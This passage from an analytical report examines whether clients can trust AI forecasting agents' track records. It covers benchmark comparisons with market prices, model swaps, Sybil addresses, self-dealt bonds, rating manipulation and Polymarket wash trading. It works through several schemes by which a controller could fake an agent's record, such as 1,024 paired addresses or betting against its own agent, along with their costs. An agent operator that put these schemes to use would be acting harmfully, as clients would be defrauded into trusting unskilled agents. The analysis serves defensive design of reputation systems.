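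A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus doesn't have this weakness, because people and bots competed in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = .935). A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. According to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, so a controller can soon rent similar skill without building anything.

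Matching human forecasters is easier than beating the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices on the day forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better. Cassi's entry came closest to being significantly better, with an edge of 0.022, followed by the superforecasters with 0.017. Because others had already singled out these two, the paper also considers them without the correction, and both then beat the price (*p* = .004 and .017).

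ForecastBench gives entrants a market price, and its own models depend heavily on it. They typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 points. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9.

The price that entrants saw was ten days older than the one used for scoring. The older price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the newer one 0.077, a gap more than a third the size of Cassi's edge. An agent compared with an older price could appear skilled by copying newer ones, so a client must compare it with the market price at the moment of the forecast.

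The evidence for an edge is even weaker in the client's own example. Dominus mentions a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve rate decisions in which AI only matched the market.

### When the controller replaces the model

In Foresight Arena's reference agent, the controller can replace the model by changing one setting, and the address's track record simply continues.

The difference in skill between two models can be as large as the edge a track record is meant to detect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later. But Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10% in three days of simulated trading on Polymarket, while the older Opus 4.5 had lost 2.7% in a month with real money. Three days are too few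 to rank the two models, but the client can't assume that a newer replacement is at least as good.

An honest controller's old record keeps some value. Suppose an agent's edge typically rises or falls by 0.015 when the model changes. A record of 350 forecasts measures the old model's edge with a standard error of 0.008. The uncertainty about the new model's edge is then

$$\sqrt{0.008^2 + 0.015^2} = 0.017,$$

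which is about what 80 forecasts by the new model would give. However long the old record was, it could never be worth more than 100 new forecasts.

A dishonest controller can exploit the lifetime average. It might use an expensive model to earn an average Alpha Score of 0.02 over 350 forecasts, then switch to copying the price, which scores zero. After another 350 forecasts the average would still be 0.01, and further copying would never push it below zero. Clients should judge an agent by its recent forecasts, leaving out those that repeat the price.

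The track record could also list a version with each forecast and start a new count whenever the version changes. Some ForecastBench entries already include a date, such as Cassi-2026-05-10. The version would have to cover more than the model, since Cassi AI also improved its system by changing how it gathers and combines information. Proof of which program ran could reveal changes that a controller makes secretly. But an agent that makes 350 forecasts in three months and changes version every month would never make enough forecasts with one version to confirm an edge of 0.02.

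## One party behind many addresses

Replacing the model puts two forecasters behind one address. A controller can also do the opposite and put a single forecaster behind hundreds of addresses. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, gave this trick its name and showed why it is so hard to prevent. In an agent market, a dishonest controller can use extra addresses in at least four ways:

1. It can abandon an address whose forecasts have failed and return as a newcomer.
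2. It can split one wager among several addresses, so that one opinion looks like several.
3. It can make different forecasts from different addresses and show clients only the luckiest one.
4. It can praise its own agent from addresses that pass for customers.

### Why a market can't count its participants

Douceur imagined a computer that receives messages from strangers and has to work out how many separate parties sent them. It can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or let participants it has already accepted vouch for new ones.

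A test of whether addresses belong to different parties has to use up a resource that each party has in limited supply, such as computing power. The computer running the test might give every address a puzzle and a time limit. But a party with 1,000 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as 1,000 participants. Every address must also take the test at the same moment, since otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles in turn. If newcomers instead need five existing participants to vouch for them, a cheat that gets five addresses accepted can vouch for as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

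A bond is the same kind of test, with money as the limited resource. A controller with $1 million can put $1,000 behind each of 1,000 addresses at once. A controller with only $1,000 can bond them one at a time, as long as it gets the money back each time. Bonds therefore can't prove that two addresses have different controllers. They may still make extra addresses unprofitable, depending on what the controller wants them for.

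### Starting again under a new name

An agent that forfeits a bond can't recover the money by changing its address, but it can escape its record of failure. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how this harms everyone else.

In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Anyone can look up the past actions under any name. After each round, some members leave and newcomers replace them.

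When members can't change names, they can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, but if new names are easy to get, a cheater can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community could threaten to end all cooperation after a single betrayal, but then one malicious member or one accidental betrayal would end cooperation for everyone.

The remedy is for veterans to cheat newcomers so often that a member who betrays someone and starts again under a new address loses more than the betrayal gained. If a tenth of the members leave each round, veterans must cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet. Honest members normally go through this once, while dishonest members go through it again after every betrayal. The community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would earn. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better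 in a large community where members occasionally make mistakes.

In practice, newcomers' dues are milder. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and card traders who expect the newcomer to send their card first. They also found that dues are less wasteful when they benefit someone than when newcomers spend their time on low-stakes dealings with one another. By the same reasoning, an unknown agent should probably offer its first clients a discount instead of working for months on tiny jobs at full price.

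Building a record of bonded forecasts is also a form of dues. In the earlier example, a $1,000 bond costs an unreliable agent $310 on average and a reliable one $60, so a record of ten forecasts costs them $3,100 and $600 respectively. An agent that can take $10,000 from each client can pay either sum again under a new name and still profit.

### Why splitting a wager changes nothing

The weighted-score pool handles the second trick well. A forecaster with wager *m<sub>i</sub>* and score *s<sub>i</sub>* receives *m<sub>i</sub>*(1 + *s<sub>i</sub>* − *A*), where *A* is the average score weighted by wager.

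Suppose it divides the wager into two parts, *m′* and *m″*, and submits the same forecast from two addresses. Both addresses get the same score. The total wagered and the weighted average don't change either, so the two payouts add up to

$$m'(1+s_i-A)+m''(1+s_i-A)=m_i(1+s_i-A).$$

In the earlier pool, the forecaster that wagered $100 on a probability of 0.8 gained $14.25 when the event happened. If it had split the same wager across ten addresses, with $10 at each, it would have gained $1.425 per address, or $14.25 in total. The other forecasters' payouts would not have changed.

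The sybilproofness that Lambert and colleagues proved covers only addresses that submit the same forecast. If the forecasts differ, the controller earns less on average, because a group's expected payout is highest only when every member states the probability it really believes. But the difference can be very small. If the same forecaster wagers $50 on a probability of 1.0 and $50 on 0.6, its combined result is $2 worse, whether or not the event happens.

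For those $2 it gets a choice of track records:

| | Brier score of a single 0.8 forecast | Score at the 1.0 address | Score at the 0.6 address |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The event happens | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 |
| It doesn't | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 |

Lower scores are better, so one of the two addresses always looks better than the single address would have. The controller can keep that one and drop the other. Splitting doesn't raise the controller's total payout, which covers both addresses, but it can improve the track record shown to a client, who sees one address at a time.

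If one party forecasts 80% from ten addresses, a client that counts addresses can mistake them for ten forecasters who agree. Weighting each forecast by the money staked on it removes the advantage of using many addresses, but it gives richer parties more influence.

### Keeping only the lucky address

A controller with enough addresses can produce an excellent record without knowing anything about the events it bets on. Suppose it opens 1,024 addresses and pairs them off. In each pair, one address bets $10 on an event and the other bets $10 against it, at even odds. Whatever happens, 512 addresses win. The controller drops the losers, pairs the winners and starts again.

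| Round | Addresses betting | Bets | Fees at 1% of all stakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | $102.40 |
| 2 | 512 | 256 | $51.20 |
| 3 | 256 | 128 | $25.60 |
| 4 to 9 | 128 falling to 4 | 126 | $25.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | $0.20 |
| **Total** | | **1,023** | **$204.60** |

After ten rounds, one address has won all ten of its bets. The controller has paid every lost bond to itself, so the record costs it only about $205 in fees. By playing the bets one at a time, it needs only $20 plus the fees on hand, rather than $10,240, and can finish in about six weeks if each bet settles within an hour. If the rules destroyed losing bonds instead of paying them to the winner, the same record would cost about $10,230.

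This could easily mislead the client. An agent that is right 90% of the time wins ten out of ten about 35% of the time, while a single guesser does so once in 1,024 tries. The record therefore appears to be 357 times as common among good agents as among guessers, far above the ratio of 80 that the client requires. But if every imitator is willing to spend $205, every imitator has such a record, compared with only about 35% of good agents, so the client should treat it as a slightly bad sign.

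Independent bond-takers who offer fair odds don't prevent the trick. A controller betting against them with 1,024 guessing addresses would win as much as it lost on average, so it would again pay about $205 in fees. But it would have only a 63% chance of ending up with at least one perfect record, and its gains or losses on the bets could easily reach several hundred dollars.

The trick becomes expensive when bond-takers offer terms on which ignorant agents lose money. In the central bank example, an agent stakes $1,000 to win $250, so an imitator that is right 60% of the time loses $250 per forecast on average. If it drops each address at the first failure, it needs an average of about 411 forecasts to get ten successes in a row, which costs about $103,000. With $10 bonds at the same odds, the cost falls to about $1,030, so the size of the bond matters as well as the record. All of this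 assumes that the imitator loses its bonds to somebody else.

A longer record also makes success by luck less likely. To win 20 self-dealt bets out of 20, a controller would need more than a million addresses and pay about $210,000 in fees, even at $10 a bet. The client's best earlier test, an average Alpha Score of at least 0.02 over 351 forecasts, is similarly hard to pass by luck if the market price is accurate. An agent that departs from an even-odds price by 15 points at random would pass it about once in 18 million tries. Luck is therefore a serious worry only when records are short, unless the controller can find questions where the price is out of date.

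### What happened when ratings were free

The largest body of evidence on Sybil addresses in agent markets concerns ratings. Xiong and colleagues counted registrations and collected all 155,300 ratings on ERC-8004's registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files that the ratings link to, and data on the fees that reviewers paid and the x402 payments that agents received.

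In one analysis, an agent's average rating met none of the four conditions that any trust signal would have to meet in a market with cheats.

The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. On Ethereum, some reviewers who used the tag "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 entries were agent revenue figures in the hundreds or thousands, which the plain average mixes with ordinary scores.

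A few hostile reviewers must not be able to move the average at will. The registry accepts almost any number, so one rating is enough. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

$$(n+1)t-nm$$

moves the average to any target *t*. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. Capping ratings at 100 helps less than one might expect, because most agents have so few. The median agent on each chain needed only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

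Each rating must reflect real dealings between the reviewer and the agent. Depending on the chain, 98.7% to 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without saying so, but on Base only 6.2% had ever sent the type of payment x402 normally uses.

Faking a rating must cost more than it can earn. The median fee for a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments, which is 259 times the fee.

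To look for actual manipulation, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's address. They flagged reviewers whose money came from a common source:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
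| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, 45 flagged reviewers wrote nearly all the ratings. An owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by sending a little money to a new address and rating from there.

Addresses funded from the same source may still have different controllers, since a platform might send every new user enough to cover the first fees. That explanation is less likely for the largest groups, whose members worked through long lists of agents and gave them the same scores and tags. It isn't clear that they were all trying to inflate reputations. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The method will also miss a controller that funds each address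 from a different source.

Reviewers posted no bond on these ratings and could lose only the fee, so the study shows what happens when claims are almost free and can't show how bonded forecasts would fare. Xiong and colleagues recommend raising the cost of a rating in line with its influence, for example by requiring a stake that the reviewer loses if the rating is successfully disputed. Such a stake would be harder to run than a bond on a forecast, because a customer's satisfaction is harder to check than a forecast's outcome. They also recommend accepting only ratings that refer to a real payment, but a controller could meet that requirement by paying its own agent, which would cost it little more than the transaction fees.

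### Giving new addresses little influence

A client can limit how much any new address can influence it, instead of keeping Sybil addresses out. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes such a method, the influence limiter, for websites that recommend books or films. It would suit a client that combines many agents' forecasts.

The client decides how much total damage *c* it can accept from up to *n* fake addresses. Each address starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*. When a forecast comes from an address, the client moves its own estimate towards that forecast, but only as far as it can while keeping the worst possible increase in error within the address's allowance. After the event, the client adds any improvement to the allowance or subtracts any damage.

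Suppose the client measures damage in squared error and sets *c* = 1 and *n* = 1,000, so a new address gets an allowance of 0.001. The client's estimate is 60% and the new address forecasts 100%. If the client adopted that forecast and the event didn't happen, its squared error would be 1 instead of 0.36. That increase is far more than the allowance, so the client moves only to about 60.08%. If the event happens, the allowance grows to about 0.0017. A thousand liars acting together could add no more than 1 to the client's total error, the same as one forecast that is certain and wrong.

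This protection means that an honest newcomer takes longer to gain the client's trust. If it keeps saying 100% about events that the client puts at 60%, it must be right 15 times in a row before the client gives its predictions full weight. Protection against a million addresses would raise that to about 28 times. The information the client wastes grows with the logarithm of *n*, and Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same guarantee must waste about that much in the worst case. No useful method can therefore withstand an unlimited number of addresses, because it would have to ignore honest newcomers forever.

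Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) got a stronger result in *DSybil* by assuming more about honest users. On sites such as Digg, where readers voted for news stories, a small number of active voters had voted for most of the good ones. DSybil finds those voters for each reader. It stops giving anyone more credit once voters the reader already trusts are providing enough help, so Sybil addresses have few chances to earn trust by repeating what others say. In tests on a year of Digg data, only about 12% of its recommendations were bad, even with 10 billion fake votes per story against an average of 1,239 honest ones. DSybil still needs to limit the number of addresses, which it does by making each one solve a one-minute puzzle every week. With that limit, someone would need a million hijacked computers to cast 10 billion votes.

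Both methods learn from many small decisions, where an early mistake results in a dull article or a slightly worse estimate, so they are of little help to a client making a single $10,000 decision.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) comes closer to the client's problem because its protocol learns from the outcomes of users' dealings with one another. In the version described in Christiano (2014), a central program stores, for each pair of users, the probability that it will let them deal with each other. The probabilities all start at 1, and the program adjusts them based on what users gained or lost. The guarantee holds even if most users are malicious, and it doesn't require users to meet the same partner twice.

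Honest users suffer losses while the protocol identifies malicious ones. If users have *k* dealings each on average, the 2014 version limits the honest users' combined loss from each additional dishonest user to roughly *k*<sup>2/3</sup> times the largest possible loss in one dealing. No protocol can guarantee a limit below about *k*<sup>1/2</sup> times that loss. With 1,000 dealings each, and leaving out constant factors, the 2014 version's limit is 100 times the largest loss and the best possible limit is about 32 times. Losses of that size may be acceptable when users exchange small favours, but they would be ruinous with $10,000 at risk in each dealing.

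The limit also applies per dishonest user, so it rises with every address a controller adds. Christiano assumes users have verifiable identities, so somebody else must solve the Sybil problem first. The protocol then stops a known number of bad users from doing disproportionate harm, but it doesn't ensure honest users gain by following it.

### Limiting what clients can pay

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the money at risk directly. In this payment system, each agent states in dollars how much it trusts particular other agents. A client can pay a stranger only if a chain of trust connects them, for example from the client to an agent it has used before and from that agent to the stranger. Each link must have enough unused trust to cover the payment, but a client can combine several chains if one is not enough.

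The payment goes through immediately, and the system reserves the same amount of trust on every link. If the client is satisfied, the system restores that trust and the client gains a direct link to the agent it paid. A complaint permanently removes the reserved trust.

Suppose honest agents have extended trust to a group of cheats through two links, worth $10 each. Any payment from an honest agent to the group has to cross one of these links, so honest agents can never have more than $20 at risk with the group at one time. The cheats can open 10,000 more addresses and declare unlimited trust in one another without raising that limit. In tests with up to 10,000 fake addresses, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under simpler rules that counted positive ratings or added up reported business, the amount rose in proportion to the number of addresses.

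A new agent can pay a nonrefundable fee to get its first link from a TrustRoot, one of a set of trusted agents. The fee equals the amount of trust the agent receives. An unknown agent that wanted to handle $10,000 immediately would have to give up $10,000. This removes the profit from a single theft, but it also makes the job pointless for an honest agent. A new agent could instead start with a small fee and earn more trust from satisfied customers.

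This safety also blocks many transactions between honest users. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between randomly chosen pairs. With chains of at most two links and one chain per payment, the system allowed 13% of them. With up to ten links and eight chains, it allowed 50%, and most of the others were impossible under any settings because the network didn't contain enough trust. In a much denser simulated network, nearly all payments went through. Approving a payment over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents, roughly three times as much as an ordinary transfer.

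Malicious customers can also use up trust between honest agents by complaining about good work. AgentValve limits this by requiring them to earn trust through purchases before they can send payments through honest agents. If chains have at most six links, these customers can destroy at most $5 of trust for each dollar they have paid honest agents.

AgentValve limits how much cheats can hold at one moment but not how much they can steal over time, which is a bigger problem for the client with $10,000. If a customer doesn't complain before a deadline, the system returns the reserved trust to the agent. A buyer of data will probably notice a bad purchase within a day, but a client whose savings an agent manages may not notice a theft for a year. By then the agent could have used the same trust to rob several other clients. A longer deadline would reduce this risk but also tie up trust that honest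 agents need.

### Entry fees

A simple fee for each new address affects the four tricks very differently. If each address costs $10, the extra cost to a cheat is:

| Trick | New addresses | Extra cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting again after a betrayal | 1 | $10 |
| Splitting one wager among ten addresses | 9 | $90 |
| Adding five false ratings | 5 | $50 |
| Winning ten self-dealt bets out of ten | 1,024 | $10,240 |

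The fee works well against the lucky address, because an honest agent pays it once and the cheat pays it 1,024 times. It would make a single theft of $10,000 unprofitable, although a cheat that showed the record to two clients would still profit. The fee does almost nothing to deter a thief that needs only one new name per victim.

A fee large enough to stop that thief would keep out many honest agents. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with a model in which a fee matters only a hundredth as much to rich members as to poor ones. A member who cheats gains an extra 1, so the fee has to be at least 100 to deter the rich. A member who stays for ten rounds can earn only about 10, so no poor member would join.

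Friedman and Resnick also considered a bond in place of a fee. An honest member would get the bond back, but someone would have to decide who had misbehaved, and Friedman and Resnick expected internet users to distrust any authority with that power. Bonded forecasts avoid this problem because a resolver only has to establish whether an event happened, but they don't punish theft.

### Ties to a legal person

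An authority that gives each person exactly one identity would prevent most of these tricks. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the published papers either recommended some form of certification or named the problem without solving it. It also points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate.

Certificates needn't reveal who someone is. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, and explained the cryptography with an envelope lined with carbon paper:

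1. A controller writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with its legal name.
2. The certifier checks that this person hasn't asked before and signs the envelope without opening it.
3. The carbon paper copies the certifier's signature onto the sheet inside.
4. The controller opens the envelope and uses the signed sheet as proof that its new name is the only one it has.

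The certifier knows who has a name but not which name it is. The controller should wait before using the name, because otherwise the certifier could guess which one it is from the timing. Other members can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a certificate. In the model, this restores nearly full cooperation and, unlike an entry fee, doesn't exclude the poor.

For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the controller, because a controller can start as many agents as it likes and certifying each one would achieve little. All of a controller's forecasts would then go on one record, including those of the 1,023 agents that failed alongside the one that got all ten right. This would be awkward for a company that runs several honest agents of different quality, though the record could list each agent separately as long as the client could see them all.

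A certificate that openly names the controller would help the client with $10,000 more. If the agent stole the money, the client could sue and might recover far more than any bond. But all users, including honest ones, would lose privacy. Yu and colleagues note that checking passports or credit cards scares people away, and that text-message checks fail when an attacker can get cheap phone accounts. Companies are a further problem because one person can often set up several.

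People can also sell the use of their identities. Resnick and Sami mention a side market where publishers paid genuine Digg users to vote for their articles, and Yu and colleagues count bribed and stolen identities as Sybils along with invented ones. If people rented out their certificates for $5 each, a controller would pay $5,120 for the 1,024 it needs to get a perfect record, which is half of what it could take from one client. So even a good identity check works better when the client also asks for a long record and large bonds.

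## When the forecaster controls the other side of the bond

A controller that bets against its own agent from a second address risks almost nothing. In the central bank example, it would put up both the $1,000 and the $250 and get all of it back whether or not the cut came. Its only costs would be fees and, if the money stayed locked for a month, about $5 in interest.

Traders have taken both sides of their own bets on a large scale at very little cost. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study of Polymarket, describes a group of 1,028 addresses that traded $407 million of contracts, almost entirely with one another. Together, the addresses lost $511, or about $1.26 per million dollars traded. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time.

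### Beating an opponent who wants to lose

Self-dealing can also make an agent look skilled. The controller picks an event that everybody considers 99% likely, and the agent bets $1,000 on it at even odds. A confederate takes the other side, which no honest stranger would do. When the event happens, the agent appears to have won $1,000 from somebody who thought the chance was 50%. If the agent makes ten such bets on unrelated events, it has about a 90% chance of winning them all, which would give its address a recorded profit of $10,000.

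A client could even mistake this for an exceptional edge. If the client calculates the Alpha Score using the bet's odds as the market price, the agent scores almost 0.25 per successful forecast, over ten times the 0.02 that would be impressive in a real forecaster. The client should instead use the price on an independent market at the time of the forecast. That price would be about 99%, so the edge would disappear.

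The controller also must not dominate the market. Sirolly and colleagues describe a thinly traded contract on an American football award in which one address took part in 24 early trades that made up more than half of the total volume. In just over a minute, that address and a linked one raised the implied chance that a certain player would lose from 94.9% to 98.4%, and no one else traded in between.

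Some Polymarket addresses already have the kind of record that a dishonest forecaster would want. An address called Mazric bet about $19,000 on one side of a baseball game, and one called Therzia bet about $15,000 on the other. Both held their bets to the end, and Mazric won what Therzia lost. They belonged to a group of 514 addresses that gained or lost an average of $17,134 each, but together finished only $1,347 ahead. The winning addresses must have gained about $4.4 million, nearly all of it from the losing ones. Sirolly and colleagues think the group held such bets to disguise its self-trading, but anyone shown only the winning addresses would see what looked like very successful bettors.

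### What the controller really loses

Suppose the controller supplies a share *s* of the money on the other side of a bond *B*. If the forecast fails, the rules destroy a share *b* of the bond and divide the rest among the bond-takers in proportion to what they put up. The bond then splits into three parts:

- *bB* disappears.
- (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*)*B* goes to independent bond-takers.
- (1 − *b*)*sB* returns to the controller.

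The controller's real loss is the sum of the first two parts,

$$B[b + (1-b)(1-s)].$$

If the controller supplies 90% of the money against a $1,000 bond, a wrong forecast loses it $100 when the rules destroy none of the bond and $550 when they destroy half. The table uses these losses, the earlier accuracies of 70% and 95%, and a cost of one cent for each dollar locked up. As before, it leaves out what bond-takers pay for a correct forecast.

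| | Nothing destroyed | Half destroyed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real loss if the forecast fails | $100 | $550 |
| Average cost to an unreliable self-dealer | $40 | $175 |
| Average cost to a reliable agent with independent bond-takers | $60 | $60 |

The unreliable agent gains $100 if the client trusts it. When the rules destroy nothing, it profits from posting the bond and even pays less than the honest agent does. When they destroy half, the bond would cost it more than $100, so posting the bond remains a credible signal of reliability.

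A larger bond can't replace destruction. Without destruction, the bond would have to exceed $2,500 to deter the self-dealer, but a reliable agent with independent bond-takers won't post more than $1,667. If the rules destroy half, any bond between $571 and $1,667 deters the self-dealer but not the reliable agent. If the controller supplies all the money on the other side, the lower limit rises only to $625.

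Keeping the controller's share low is hard. If the first taker gets the bet, the controller can take it before anyone else does. An auction doesn't help either, because a confederate whose stake stays with the same controller can outbid every stranger. A client that doesn't know the bond-takers should therefore assume that *s* is 1, which leaves a real loss of only *bB*. Deterring the unreliable agent then requires destroying more than 30% of a $1,000 bond.

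The client could also take the other side itself, since it knows it isn't a confederate. On the original terms, however, it would lose an average of $125 per forecast to an agent whose events happen 90% of the time. After four forecasts, its average losses would add up to the $500 it hoped to earn by hiring a reliable agent.

### Where the forfeited money goes

Destroying part of the bond weakens the incentive to find bad forecasts. Suppose a bond-taker puts up $250 against a $1,000 bond on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. It gains $250 on average if it receives the whole bond when the forecast fails, but only $50 if it receives half. If recognising a weak forecast requires $100 of research, the bond-taker would pay for it in the first case but not in the second.

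Destroying part of a forfeited bond also reduces what honest agents earn. A bond-taker that believes the forecast event has an 80% chance of happening will risk up to $250 to win a $1,000 bond, but only $125 if half the bond is destroyed and it can win just $500. An agent whose events happen 90% of the time then earns $12.50 per forecast on average instead of $125. The rules should therefore destroy little more than is needed to make self-dealing unprofitable.

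The money can also go to a common pool or to the people whom the forecast harmed:

| Destination | What a self-dealer can recover | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Bond-taker | Up to the whole bond | Bets with oneself are almost free |
| Common pool | Its own share of the pool | The pool's owners gain when forecasts fail |
| Injured party | Whatever it can claim through false victims | Somebody must decide who suffered a loss |
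| Destruction | Nothing | Nobody profits from catching a bad forecast |

Paying forfeited bonds into a common pool prevents self-dealing about as well as destroying them does, unless the controller owns much of the pool. But the pool's owners shouldn't also resolve the forecasts, since they would have a reason to declare correct ones wrong.

A bonded forecast may not have an obvious victim, so compensating injured parties can be hard, even though it sounds fairest. If the rules compensate everyone who bought the forecast, the controller can buy it through a hundred of its own addresses, paying the purchase price to itself, and then claim most of the compensation.

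Developers have made this choice differently in several prototypes, though none is evidence that a rule works. ToXMon's *Vouch*, a system for betting on personal promises, requires a challenger to post a bond of at least 10% and lets the winner withdraw the stakes. Under such a rule, a controller that challenges its own agent could recover everything. In tang-vu's *verity*, forfeited money goes to a treasury meant to protect customers. A wrong market forecast costs the agent 20% of its bond, so in a demonstration it lost 400 of its 2,000 tokens. A client that looked only at the size of the bond would overestimate the amount at risk on that forecast fivefold.

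ETHGlobal's *VeriBond* (2026) describes a system in which the developers can set how much of a forfeited stake goes to the protocol, the market and a reward fund. Each agent has its own reward vault, which can pay it a bonus for correct claims. A client would have to check that the money an agent forfeits can't end up in that agent's vault and later be paid back to it.

### Challenging one's own claim

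UMA, where the proposer and the disputer of an answer post equal bonds, has a rule against a very similar trick. A dishonest proposer might watch for an honest dispute and quickly submit its own from a second address. If the winner received the loser's whole bond, the proposer would recover its full loss through the second address, and the honest disputer would earn nothing.

UMA's *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* gives this as the reason the winner gets only half of the loser's bond. With a $10,000 bond, the liar puts up $20,000 across its two addresses and gets back $15,000. The other $5,000 goes to a contract called the Store. In the formula above, *b* is one half and *s* is 1.

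This can make it unprofitable to try false answers in the hope that nobody notices. Suppose a false answer has a 1% chance of escaping notice. If self-disputes were free, the liar could profit even when success was worth very little. If each failure costs $5,000, the liar profits on average only when success is worth more than $495,000. The Store receives the same amount whichever side loses, so this payment gives its owners no reason to favour one answer.

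The rule also makes delay expensive. According to a comment in UMA's code, reproduced by the software-flaw database Vulners, part of the bond must be forfeited so that delay costs money "even if the proposer and disputer are the same party". On Polymarket, where the bond is usually $750, a self-dispute would cost $375 and postpone the result by about three or four days. An agent might well pay that to keep a failed forecast off its record until a client with $10,000 has signed up. A track record should therefore show disputed forecasts while their results are pending.

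In the version of UMA's system that OpenZeppelin (2023) audited, the contract's owner could choose what fraction of the loser's bond went to the Store instead of the winner, so it didn't have to be half. Setting it to zero would remove the protection.

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum and reports the results back to it, keeps far more of a forfeited bond. Its documentation recommends a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, for anyone who reports results. Bonds forfeited by dishonest parties go to an address controlled by the network's token holders, and only 1% of that money goes to those who defended the correct result. A liar that also defended the correct result from a second address could therefore recover at most 36 of its 3,600 ether.

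Arbitrum gives a different reason for the small reward: to stop honest defenders from wasting resources in a race to make each move first. It can pay them so little because everybody with money on the network already has a reason to defend it, and the foundation behind the network refunds defenders' transaction costs. Few people have such a reason to examine a stranger's $1,000 forecast, so a 1% reward would probably attract no bond-takers.

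### How common self-trading is

Traders use the term wash trading for self-dealing that makes a market look busier than it is. Sirolly and colleagues looked for it in every trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to 12 October 2025, a total of 29 billion shares. (A share pays $1 if its outcome happens.) Polymarket had blocked trades with the same address on both sides in April 2023, so the task was mainly to find separate addresses that acted together. The method has three steps:

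1. Each address gets a starting score from 0 to 1, equal to the fraction of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position, meaning that it got rid of nearly everything it had bought.
2. The program replaces each score with the average of the starting score and the scores of the address's trading partners, giving more weight to partners it traded with more. It repeats this until the scores settle.
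3. In each market, the program looks for a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that separates a group trading mainly with itself from everybody else. It flags trades in which both addresses score above the threshold.

Two addresses that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. An honest professional trader may also close every position, but its customers often hold theirs until the outcome. If the customers never close a position and deal only with this trader, the trader's score settles at two thirds, which is too low to flag.

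The method flagged 24.2% of all shares traded. The proportion reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% in the summer of 2025 and returned to about 20% that October. It was 45% in sports markets and 3% in cryptocurrency markets. A single fixed threshold would have flagged 18.0% of all shares if set at 0.99 and 29.2% if set at 0.9.

These figures count shares, so they can overstate the money involved. Traders can inflate a share count most cheaply by trading contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on one Romanian presidential candidate, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of the shares.

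Nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check the results against. The method clearly misses some groups, including one of 1,816 addresses that traded mostly with one another while the central address always kept at least 3,000 shares. It also flagged nothing in the market on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election, because no threshold separated a closed group well enough. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the presidential market (Fortune, 2024).

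For bonded forecasts, the most important gap is that the method looks for addresses that close their positions, while a controller faking a track record would buy both sides and hold them until the outcome. The method flagged at most about 2% of the weekly volume from addresses that only bought, which may mean that such self-dealing was rare or that the method missed it. Most Polymarket wash traders probably had another aim. Many users expected the company to give tokens to active traders, so large trading volumes might have earned them money.

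Dubach's later study, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), used simpler tests, looking for direct self-trades and quick round trips in 600 Polymarket markets. These made up a median of 1% of a market's trading, and 22% at most. Dubach calls this a lower bound, and the tests miss schemes that use many addresses. A low median can also hide a large total. Sirolly and colleagues flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets, so their median was zero even though they flagged almost a quarter of all shares traded.

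Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) summarises a Wired report on $284 million in questionable trades on Ethiopia's election. Polymarket told Wired it had blocked the accounts, but didn't explain why the trading had gone on for months.

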